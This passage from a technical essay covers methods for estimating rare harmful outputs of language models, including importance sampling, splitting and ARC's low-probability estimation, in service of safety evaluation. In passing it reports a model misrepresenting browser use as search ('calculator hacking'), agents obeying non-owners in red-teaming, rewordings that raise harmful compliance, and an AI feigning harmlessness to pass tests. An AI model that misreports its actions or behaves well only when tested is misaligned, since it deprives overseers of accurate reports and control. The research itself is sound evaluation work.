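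*Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary page about Anthropic's internal audits, reports 2,300 sessions per model, from about 1,150 scenarios. Even if all the sessions were independent and free of failures, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.13% within the audit. That bound doesn't account for differences between the audit and ordinary use.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that come with its models, present the results as comparisons between models. The September 2026 card describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. In a separate report on automated alignment research, Anthropic calls evaluations like Petri "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

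*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes a manual red-teaming exercise in which twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts and access to files. Its eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners. These cases show that such failures happen, but we can't estimate their rate without a count of comparable attempts.

OpenAI predicts rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use by sampling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations at random, had a new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared this method with the difficult prompts used in OpenAI's system cards, which had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by at least half after a release, the random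 conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the difficult prompts 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

| Exercise | Attempts | What the evaluators counted | Rate in ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, 2025 | 555 transcripts per model | Judges' scores from 0 to 1 | No |
| Petri 2.0, 2026 | 362 transcripts per model | Judges' scores from 0 to 1 | No |
| Anthropic's internal audit | 2,300 sessions per model | Scores on about 30 traits | No, models compared |
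| Shapira and colleagues | Two weeks, twenty researchers | Eleven case studies | No |
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations across four models | 20 kinds of misbehaviour | Yes |

Rates estimated by sampling can also be badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They could discover the error by repeating the same count after release. A red team's count of successful attacks can't be checked this way because it doesn't predict a frequency.

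### Proposals and new kinds of harm

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its sampling method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, and OpenAI concludes that red-teaming remains necessary.

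A search can help estimate the probability of rare failures by showing where to sample. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* describes models that learn to imitate the distribution of prompts among cases where the target model misbehaved. Drawing test prompts from approximately that distribution makes rare failures common in the sample, and importance weights can then correct the estimate to reflect ordinary use. The estimate can still miss kinds of failure that the search never found, which is one reason ARC is interested in low-probability estimation methods that don't require a known failure.

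Red-teaming also improves the judge. If a judge has been missing manipulation and a red team finds one case of it, the evaluator can add that case to the judge's instructions and have the judge reread the samples it has already passed. This needs no new draws from the base distribution, and it may reveal a measurable harm rate where the judge had found no harm.

Ordinary samples can also reveal new kinds of harm. Williams and colleagues used a program to review the simulated replies and found "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. It was the only new kind of misalignment they identified in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and no adversary was involved. Red-teaming is better for finding harms too rare to appear in such a sample.

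If developers train the model until it no longer produces the ten harmful replies, the lower bound of one in ten million disappears, but the upper bound does not improve. They would learn more by training on only five of the ten and then computing the new probabilities of the other five. If those have hardly fallen, the model has probably learned to avoid only the replies it was trained on, and similar ones that nobody found are likely to be as common as before.

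## Importance sampling of actions in a single context

If a red team has found a few harmful replies, importance sampling can use what it learned about where harm lies to estimate how often harm occurs. The evaluator samples actions from a proposal distribution in which harm is common, then corrects for the difference between that distribution and the base distribution. The context, such as one prompt or one morning on the market, stays fixed, whereas *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) varies the prompt and takes the model's most likely answer to each.

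### Drawing from a riskier source

Let π (pi) be the proposal distribution. The evaluator draws n actions from it, and a judge marks the harmful ones. Each harmful action gets a weight, its probability under the base divided by its probability under the proposal:

w(a) = γ(a)/π(a).

Harmless actions count as zero. The estimate of the base harm rate is the sum of the weights divided by n.

In the trading table, the traders place fake orders with probability 0.009 and set off a crash with probability 0.001, so the base harm rate is 0.010. Suppose the proposal places fake orders 30% of the time and sets off a crash 20% of the time. A fake order then has a weight of 0.009/0.3 = 0.03, and a crash has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. The average contribution per draw is 0.3 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.010, which matches the base harm rate.

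This works for almost any proposal. The expected contribution of one draw is

Σ π(a)·γ(a)/π(a) = Σ γ(a) = γ(H), summed over the harmful actions.

The proposal's probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions. This requires π(a) to be above zero for every harmful action the base can take, which is called the support condition. If the proposal never placed fake orders, the estimate would settle at 0.001 however many actions the evaluator drew.

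For a language model, the evaluator needs each sampled reply's probability under both the base and the proposal, and small differences between the two multiply across tokens. If the proposal gives each token of a 200-token reply 5% less probability than the base does, the reply's weight is about 28,500.

### The ideal proposal and the number of draws

An unbiased estimate can still be badly wrong in any one run. Its variance is

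(1/n)·[Σ γ(a)²/π(a) − γ(H)²], again summed over the harmful actions.

With the proposal above, the importance sampling estimate has a variance of 0.000175/n. Plain sampling from the base has a variance of 0.0099/n, so it needs about 57 times as many draws for the same precision.

The variance falls to zero if the proposal samples only harmful actions, in the same proportions as the base. In the table, this ideal proposal would place fake orders 90% of the time and set off a crash 10% of the time. Every weight would be 0.01, so a single draw would give the base harm rate. Building this proposal requires already knowing that rate, because each of its probabilities is γ(a)/γ(H), but practical proposals can aim to approximate it.

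Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that match this aim. If h is the proposal's own harm rate, the variance is

(γ(H)²/n)·[(1 − h)/h + χ²/h].

The first part shrinks as harm becomes more common under the proposal. In the second part, χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the proposal's mix of harms differs from the base's. The example has h = 0.5 and χ² = 0.375, so the parts are 1 and 0.75. Pushing a proposal harder towards harm usually reduces the first part, but it may increase the second if the proposal concentrates on the harms that are easiest to produce.

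Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out roughly how many draws an evaluator needs. For each harmful action, divide its probability under the ideal proposal by its probability under the actual one. In the example, this ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3 for fake orders and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the crash. The required sample size is on the order of e^D, where

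D = Σ γ_H(a)·ln(γ_H(a)/π(a))

and γ_H is the ideal proposal. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and e^D is the geometric mean of the ratios, counting each harmful action as often as the base takes it. It comes to about 2.5 here. For plain sampling, the ratio is 1/γ(H) for every harmful action, so e^D is 100. These figures mark the scale at which the estimate starts to be any good, and a precise one takes more draws.

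Importance sampling can require far fewer samples than plain sampling. For example, a fair coin lands heads at least 90 times in 100 tosses with a probability of about 1.5 in 10^17. Estimating that probability to within about 10% by plain sampling would take more than 10^18 sets of 100 tosses. An evaluator who instead tosses a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and reweights the results needs about 500 sets.

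The rule works when the logarithm of the ratio doesn't vary much from one harmful action to another. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that doesn't require this. The estimate becomes reliable if and only if the ratio is small compared with n for nearly every harmful action the base would produce. The paper also suggests that plain sampling may converge faster than the best proposal when there are enough draws for both to work, so importance sampling is mainly useful when harm is very rare.

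### A steady estimate that is eleven times too low

Suppose a firm's base distribution includes two kinds of harmful action. Fake orders make up 1 in 10,000 actions and trades on leaked information make up 1 in 100,000, so the base harm rate is 0.011%. The evaluator has thought only of leaked information, so half the draws from the proposal are trades on leaked information and only one in a million is a fake order.

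In a sample of 1,000 draws, about 500 will be trades on leaked information, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate will be about 0.001%, with an apparent standard error of about 3% of that value. If the evaluator repeats this ten times, the results will agree closely, but almost certainly all of them will be about eleven times too low.

The proposal gives fake orders some probability, so the support condition holds and the estimate is unbiased. About one run in 1,000 will include a fake order with a weight of 0.0001/0.000001 = 100, and the estimate in that run will be 10%, about 900 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but an evaluator who does one run will nearly always get the low estimate.

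The geometric-mean rule gives a sample size of about 224,000 draws, but a sample that size has only a 20% chance of including a fake order. The rule fails because the ratio is about 909,000 for ten in every eleven harmful actions and 0.18 for the other one. The exact condition requires several million draws. Plain sampling would need far fewer, since 30,000 draws from the base have a 95% chance of including a fake order.

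With this mistake in the quantilizer's bound, the firm would calculate at q = 0.001 that at most 1% of selected actions are harmful, when the true ceiling is 11%. A thousand draws from the base with no harmful actions would have given an upper limit of 0.3% on the base harm rate. That limit is too weak to approve anything at this quantile, but it is valid, unlike the much narrower interval from the proposal.

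### Checks and mixtures

Evaluators usually judge an importance-sampling estimate by its weights. One common measure is the effective sample size, the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares, which is small when a few weights dominate. In the example, all 500 harmful draws have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum for 500 draws. Yang and colleagues warn that the measured value can stay high no matter how much harm the proposal has missed.

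The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance is very probably below that tolerance, whatever the two distributions are. The true error can take arbitrarily longer to fall. They propose instead accepting the estimate if the largest weight's share of the total is below, say, 1%. This check fails in one of their examples, where half of the target's probability is on one outcome that the proposal almost never draws. In the fake-orders example, the largest share among the harmful draws is 0.2%, so the estimate passes this check too.

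The weights of all the draws, including the harmless ones, should average 1, which gives another check. But a proposal that leaves out the fake orders lowers the average by only 0.0001, which is too small a change to detect in 1,000 draws. All of these checks use only actions that the proposal produced, so they can't detect a kind of harm that it never produced.

Evaluators can limit the damage by taking a share α (alpha) of the draws from the base distribution. Each draw then selects any given action with at least α times its base probability, so no weight can exceed 1/α. The estimate never needs more than 1/α times as many draws as plain sampling for the same precision.

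With α = ½, the combined source places fake orders about once in 20,000 draws. A sample of 1,000 still contains none 95% of the time, and the estimate is then eleven times too low. But about 59,000 draws now give a 95% chance of seeing one, compared with 3 million under the original proposal. When a fake order does appear, its weight is about 2 instead of 100.

The cap also gives a valid upper limit. If a kind of harm doesn't appear in 1,000 draws from the mixture, its probability there is at most 0.3% at 95% confidence, so its probability under the base is at most 0.6%, twice the limit from 1,000 plain draws. Importance sampling can measure known harm much more precisely, but it doesn't make the evaluator any more certain that no other kind exists.

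### Angell and colleagues' test on five models

Angell and colleagues applied the method to safety-trained language models. They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no added tricks to get around refusals. They recorded each model's reply under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 replies to each request. A judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

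| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test of one greedy reply per request would pass Llama-3.1-8B on all but about five of the 313 requests, although the model complies with most of them at least some of the time. The number of samples can also change which of two models looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples, and to more after that.

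The last column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would show at least one reply flagged as harmful, even if the model never produced one. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms on its replies are rarer, at most about 2 in 100,000 if they are spread evenly over requests. But the judge may do worse on other models' refusals, and false alarms could most easily explain the rarest harms in the table.

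For the proposal, Angell and colleagues used a version of each model altered to comply with harmful requests more often. They mixed it with the original model at each token and switched back to the original after a set number of tokens, so that only the early part of a reply affects its weight. They chose the strength of the alteration, the mixing share and the switching point using 10% of the requests, then kept these settings for the rest. A stronger alteration produced more harm but moved further from the original model. The chosen settings gave lower errors than the alternatives they tried.

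Mixing at each token gives a weaker guarantee than mixing whole replies. The proposal can still produce any reply the original can, but the cap of 1/α applies to each token separately. With α = ½ and 50 tokens before the switch, a reply's weight could be as large as 2^50, or about 10^15.

Estimates from 1,000 proposal samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary questions, with 20 leading questions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making things up). A larger model judged these replies. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy,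 which was rarer.

The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 plain samples was harmful. For Olmo, that leaves about 56 of 313 requests. The plain estimates are also rough near the bottom of their range, where they rest on only one or two harmful replies. The experiments therefore support the method for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000, but a quantilizer might need a rate of 1 in 100 million, which is 10,000 times lower.

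### What rewording did to the estimates

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each request in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and without trying to make the requests more effective. Grok-3 refused four, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewrites. Rewording alone changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.3 in 10 million to 28%. A base harm rate therefore applies to one exact prompt and may be a poor guide to the rates for the prompts people will actually use.

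They checked the high estimates by sampling from the models directly, and the rewrites that the method had picked out as dangerous did draw harmful replies more often than the original requests. In a subset of 100 requests, with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewrites. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

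Nobody has checked the low estimates in the same way. For one question, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but the worst rewrite of the question came out at 1.5 in 1,000, 300 million times higher. Confirming the lower figure by direct sampling would take about 600 billion replies. The model may be that sensitive to wording, or the proposal may have missed the main way it goes wrong on the original question, and the estimate alone can't distinguish the two. Qwen2.5-7B's estimate for the same question was exactly zero, and its worst rewrite came out at 14%.

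Angell and colleagues also used the estimates from 30% of the rewrites to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put versions of the same questions in both groups.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a model available only through a paid service. It also depends on a model judge, and reweighting doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. With enough draws, the estimate approaches the rate at which the judge flags the base's actions, including false alarms.

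Importance sampling makes the judge easier to calibrate, because people no longer have to read millions of harmless samples to find real harms to test it on. A good proposal produces 100 harms in a few hundred draws, and the weights show how common each would be under the base. If the proposal covers the kinds of harm that matter, people can read those draws and estimate the share of the base's harm that the judge catches.

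### Checking estimates at one in a billion

A proper test of the method at very low probabilities needs events whose true probability is known. Yang and colleagues used events such as "this particular token appears in the text". They sampled ordinary text from a model and summed the probabilities that the model gave the token at each position until it appeared. On average, this sum exactly equals the probability that the token appears. Every sample contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears, so the reference values were accurate to about 1% for events as rare as one in a billion. Estimating such a probability to within 10% by counting occurrences would take about 100 billion samples.

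Their own proposal is a copy of the model, trained to make the event common, with a penalty that stops it from moving too far from the original. They tested more than 300 events on two small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method needed on average more than 800 times less computing than plain sampling, including the computing used to train the proposal. For events rarer than one in 10 million, with the smaller model and 128 samples per estimate, the error in 95% of runs was on average at most a factor of about 16.

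These events are much simpler than harm. A program can check whether a token appears, and the model's probability for the token guides the training. Harm such as a misleading explanation has no such signal, and Yang and colleagues say that their penalty can't recover kinds of event that the signal systematically misses. But the results show that importance sampling can work at the rates a quantilizer needs when the evaluator can describe the whole harmful set.

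### Markov chains and step-by-step methods

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid having to build a proposal model. They give each text a score h(a) for the rare property, and sample from a tilted version of the base, with probabilities proportional to

γ(a)·e^(λh(a)).

A larger λ favours higher scores more strongly. To sample from this distribution, the researchers use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text is a modification of the one before. At each step, they cut the text at a random point and have the model write a new ending. If the score rises, the chain keeps the new text. If the score falls, the chain keeps the new text with a probability that decreases with the size of the drop. Because the model itself writes the new endings, the basic method needs only its outputs, not its weights. The researchers run chains at several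 values of λ and combine all the samples, weighting them to recover the original distribution.

They tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. One score was a readability index, so the rare event was a children's story that is very hard to read. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million stories directly, using about the same number of tokens. The chains reached scores that the direct sample never produced, and estimated probability densities orders of magnitude lower, with much narrower relative margins of error. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the lowest estimates by nearly their full value, so those are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

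Some of the least readable stories the chains found were repetitive nonsense, which the researchers might not have thought to look for. In one, about a character called "Trurururu", the syllable "ru" repeats dozens of times. The model gave this text a high probability, although a person would be very unlikely to write it.

A chain needs a score that rises gradually as it approaches the event, and harm often has no such score. Dorman and colleagues say that evaluators would have to construct a smoother substitute for properties that are nearly always zero. Yang and colleagues ran the method on events with known probabilities and got no hits on those with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. They attribute this to the chain's small modifications, which make it hard to reach a separate group of texts that shares nothing with its current one. This is the two-harms problem again, since a chain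 that has found the trades on leaked information may never reach the fake orders.

Splitting methods estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that starts with a population of samples, discards those below a threshold score, copies the survivors and modifies the copies to restore variety. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each stage. If half survive each time, 20 stages reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar sequence of increasingly severe events for models whose weights the evaluator can't see.

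The results depend on how well the score tracks progress. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of measuring progress on an event whose probability plain sampling estimated at 9.06 in 100,000. Nine versions of the method gave average estimates between 5.0 and 12.4 in 100,000, and the spread between runs was often larger than the estimate. A competing method averaged 15.4 in 100,000 and returned zero in 7.5% of its runs. These errors would be tolerable for many purposes, but the event is about 9,000 times more common than an event with a probability of one in 100 million.

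### A quantilizer is a reweighting too

Each stage of splitting is a kind of quantilizing, with q = ½ and the harm score in place of the proxy utility. A quantilizer multiplies each action's base probability by a weight v(a), which is zero below the proxy-utility threshold and never more than 1/q. Drawing actions from the base distribution and applying these weights is therefore importance sampling, with the base as the proposal and the quantilizer as the target.

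A tester can estimate the harm rate of many quantilizers from one set of judged samples. Suppose a judge has examined a million actions from the base. The tester can rank them by any proxy utility and calculate what fraction of the top 1% are harmful, which gives an estimate for q = 0.01 based on 10,000 actions. If the developers change the proxy utility, the tester can rank the same actions again without any new judging. The new estimate is unreliable if the developers used the judged actions to design the new utility, since that utility may give low scores to the harmful actions in the sample but not to similar ones outside it.

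The tester can also combine both sets of weights by drawing actions from a proposal distribution π that favors harmful actions and giving each action a the weight v(a)·γ(a)/π(a). The total weight of the harmful draws, divided by the number of all draws, estimates the quantilizer's harm rate. The tester can estimate the proxy-utility threshold from ordinary samples of γ, which nobody has to judge for harm.

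In the example with two harms, the 1,000 draws contained about 500 trades on leaked information and gave an estimated base harm rate of 1 in 100,000. At q = 0.001, this means that in the worst case 1% of selected actions would be such trades. If only 100 of the 500 trades score above the threshold, about 20% of the harm is in the top slice and the estimate falls to 0.2%. Estimating that share by testing the quantilizer's own output would take well over a thousand choices and more than a million draws from the base distribution.

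But the quantilizer also multiplies the harm that the estimate missed. If the fake orders score well, they make up 10% of the quantilizer's choices, and the estimate of 0.2% is about 50 times too low. The best protection is to draw part of the sample from the quantilizer itself. If half the draws come from it, no weight for the quantilizer's harm rate can exceed 2, by the same argument as for mixing in the base. Out of 500 draws from the quantilizer, about 50 would be fake orders, so the evaluator who had only thought of leaked information would find them, provided the judge recognized them as harmful.

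## Estimating rare failures across many contexts

A harm rate measured in one context can be a poor guide to the rate in another, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded requests. The designer needs the average harm rate over all the contexts the agent will meet, weighted by how often each occurs. A few rare prompts can account for most of that average.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center call this kind of problem low-probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They start with an input distribution D, a model M and a yes-or-no test C of the model's output. The task is to estimate

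Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is a random draw from D,

when this probability is too small for ordinary sampling to measure.

The definition assumes that the model gives one fixed output for each input, but a base distribution chooses actions at random. An evaluator can treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input, so that a single probability covers both rare contexts and rare actions within a context.

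### Two ways to search the inputs

Wu and Hilton studied small language models that always choose the next token with the highest logit, the score the model gives each token. The rare event is that the model chooses one target token. The inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long and come from eight distributions, which include strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English words in random order. Each distribution picks every token independently, so an evaluator can easily calculate the exact probability of any input, as importance sampling requires.

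Their first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the probability of each token at each position:

1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs, at first from the original distribution.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's logit.
3. Multiply each token's original probability by e^(s/T), where s is this estimated effect and T controls how strongly the method favours helpful tokens. Rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
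4. Draw the next batch from the new distribution and update the running average of the effects. Repeat for 256 batches in all.

The estimate is the average over all batches, with the usual importance weights.

ITGIS can't represent combinations of tokens. If the target is the model's top output only when the last two tokens are the same, no token helps on its own, and the method can only favour one particular pair.

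Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) accounts for combinations of tokens by scoring the whole input. Like Dorman and colleagues' method for texts, it uses a Markov chain to sample from a tilted distribution. In MHIS, an input's tilted probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(L/T), where L is the target's logit. At each step, the chain picks a random position, uses the gradient at that position to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The method discards the early part of the chain and reweights the rest.

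### Recombining activations

Both of these methods return zero if they never find an input that triggers the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can give a positive estimate without finding one. It uses the model's final activation, the 512 numbers that the model converts into logits.

QLD runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs and records the activations. It rescales them so that different directions are uncorrelated, then finds the shortest path from the average activation to the region where the model outputs the target. It splits each activation into the part along that path and the remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target. Sorting the parts lets a computer count the activations that do without checking every combination.

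Suppose a trading firm has records for 10,000 days, and a crash requires both a very large position and a very thin market. Each happens on one day in 1,000, so the record contains about ten days of each and probably none with both. Pairing every recorded position with every recorded market gives an estimated crash rate of one in a million.

The estimate is right if the two are independent. But if traders tend to take large positions in thin markets, so that both happen on one day in 20,000, the estimate is 50 times too low. The record would still have about a 61% chance of containing no such day, so the firm might not notice the connection. Rescaling the activations removes ordinary correlations but can leave this dependence in the tail.

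QLD also works best when both parts contribute equally to the event. In an idealized example with bell curves, Wu and Hilton show that an event with probability p needs about 1/p samples if only one part matters and about 1/√p if both matter equally. A one-in-a-billion event therefore needs about a billion samples in the first case and about 32,000 in the second. If one part counts twice as much as the other, it needs about 100,000.

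For comparison, they also used a simple method called Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD). It fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the tail to estimate the probability that the target's logit is the highest.

### The comparison

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers, the usual type of language model, with one, two and four layers. For each model and input distribution, they ran 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to find the true probabilities, and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model roughly 65,536 times. Plain sampling with that many runs usually finds no input that makes the model output the target token.

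They measured error with the Itakura–Saito loss. If p is the true probability and x is the estimate, the loss is

p/x − ln(p/x) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, so the rarest events count as much as the others. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

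| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Averaged over the eight input distributions, the importance samplers did best on every model, and QLD clearly beat GLD, which was barely better than always guessing the same number. MHIS had its largest lead on the four-layer model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The ranking varied a lot between input distributions. On Spanish text, MHIS did worse than both ITGIS and QLD, even on the four-layer model.

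Even the best loss, 1.48, is what an estimate would score if it were about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. With many more samples than the budget allowed, QLD improved, but its loss levelled off above that of the importance samplers, which suggests that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

The methods often gave estimates of zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator with a real base distribution wouldn't know any of those probabilities, so the table shows the methods at their best.

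### Why avoid searching for a failure?

Some failures are so hard to find that no search would succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed to look random. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, so an importance sampler would estimate its probability as zero. But treating the code as random gives a good estimate, one in 2^256.

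ARC makes the same case for catastrophic behaviour. Suppose a network classifies an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10^−40, which is far too rare to find by sampling. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that the features are independent, but it can at least show that a path to catastrophe exists.

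This could help to detect an AI system that is only pretending to be harmless. Such a system would try to behave well in tests, but it might mistake a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion times, which is too rare for a red team to see. ARC argues that a harmless system would almost never take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated, so even a rough estimate could distinguish the two.

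If a low-probability estimate changes smoothly with the model's weights, developers can also train the model to reduce it. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause the failure and train the model on them. With a method such as QLD, developers could reduce the estimated probability of a failure they had never seen. But this training also favors weights for which the estimate is too low, so developers would need a separate method to check the result.

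### What goes wrong when modelling layer by layer

ARC describes a more ambitious version of the idea, which starts with the input distribution and calculates how each layer of the network changes it. The simplest method approximates the activations at each layer by a bell curve in many dimensions, with the same averages and correlations as the true distribution. The evaluator then uses the approximation at the last layer to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

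Approximating one layer at a time loses information about how the network computed each number. In one of ARC's examples, the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second layer calculates it again and checks whether the two answers match. The answers always match, but a model of the activations that can't represent the function treats them as two independent coin flips and estimates that they match half the time.

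Allowing only sets of activations that some real input could produce would fix this but leave the problem as hard as before, because the estimate would be positive only if the evaluator had in effect found a failing input. ARC instead suggests deriving the estimate from summary properties of the activations, such as averages and correlations, without requiring that any actual distribution have all of them.

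Accurately estimating the probability that an arbitrary efficient program gives a particular output is at least NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. ARC illustrates this with logical formulas made up of many clauses, each of which rules out one of the eight settings of three yes-or-no variables. A random setting satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so for a random formula with 100 clauses, the probability of satisfying them all is about 1.6 in a million on average. This estimate is reasonable if the formula is random, but far too low if somebody chose the formula to be easy to satisfy.

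A trained network's weights are also selected, through training. ARC hopes to start with an estimate that treats the network as random, then update that estimate with the information that training used. When ARC published this programme, its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

### Multilevel splitting inside the model

Nikita Parulekar and Anqi Liu tried another way to estimate rare outputs from activations in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method uses multilevel splitting, which replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. Let s be the target's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so the target wins when s reaches zero. For a series of rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_m, with L_m = 0,

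Pr(s ≥ 0) = Pr(s ≥ L₁) × Pr(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) × … × Pr(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_(m−1)).

The method records activations from ordinary inputs, fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, and draws its starting population from that distribution. After each threshold, it copies the activations that passed and makes small random changes to the copies. The changes drift towards typical activations, and the method rejects any that would take a copy back below the threshold. Because it changes activations rather than text, it can move in tiny steps.

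Random errors in the stages partly cancel. If a population of 1,000 halves at each of 30 stages, enough to reach a probability of about one in a billion, and the errors at each stage are independent, the final estimate will typically be within about 17% of the correct probability under the fitted distribution. Systematic errors multiply, so if the fitted distribution's tail is too thin and every share comes out 10% too low, the estimate will be about 24 times too low. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, most visibly on hexadecimal strings, to a poor fit in the tail. The method may also find activations that no actual text would produce.

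### The price of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu wanted to compare methods without first adjusting their outputs, so they needed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate x, their loss is based on

∫ (t − p)·(t + z)^(−k) dt, from p to x.

The integral runs from the truth to the estimate and adds up each point's distance from the truth. The exponent k gives more weight to points near zero, which the integral covers when the estimate is too low, and the tiny constant z keeps the total finite. A final rescaling gives the same relative error about the same penalty at every level of rarity.

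With k = 2 and z = 0, the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss. With k = 1.5, the loss penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high, and with k above 1.5 it penalizes the underestimate more.

They compared their method with QLD, ITGIS and MHIS on the same three models and eight input distributions. At k = 1.5, their method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about tied with QLD on the two-layer model. The importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, scored worse because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. At k = 2, QLD beat the new method. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, which protects it from the heavy penalty for underestimates. The new method's estimates were centred closer to the true probabilities but varied more from token to token, so some were far too low.

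Underestimating the base harm rate is the dangerous error for a quantilizer, because the designer divides the estimate by q to limit harm, and the limit will be too low by the same factor. Suppose the true base harm rate is one in 10 million and the designer tolerates one in a million, so the smallest safe q is 0.1. If the estimate is ten times too low, the designer will choose q = 0.01, and as many as one in 100,000 selected actions could be harmful. If it is ten times too high, the designer will have to choose q = 1, which imitates the base distribution and loses the benefit of selection but keeps harm within the tolerance. An estimate of zero would permit any q.

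This is a reason to compare methods at k = 2 or above. It doesn't make QLD safe to rely on, because QLD tended to overestimate on three small models but nothing in the method guarantees that it will. The same reasoning would have given the firm with the thin markets an underestimate.

The true probabilities in these comparisons are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 2^32 inputs, so its estimated probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu report that this error is small compared with the spread of the methods' errors, but it still affects the scores for the rarest tokens. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits on harm.

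### Forecasting the worst prompt

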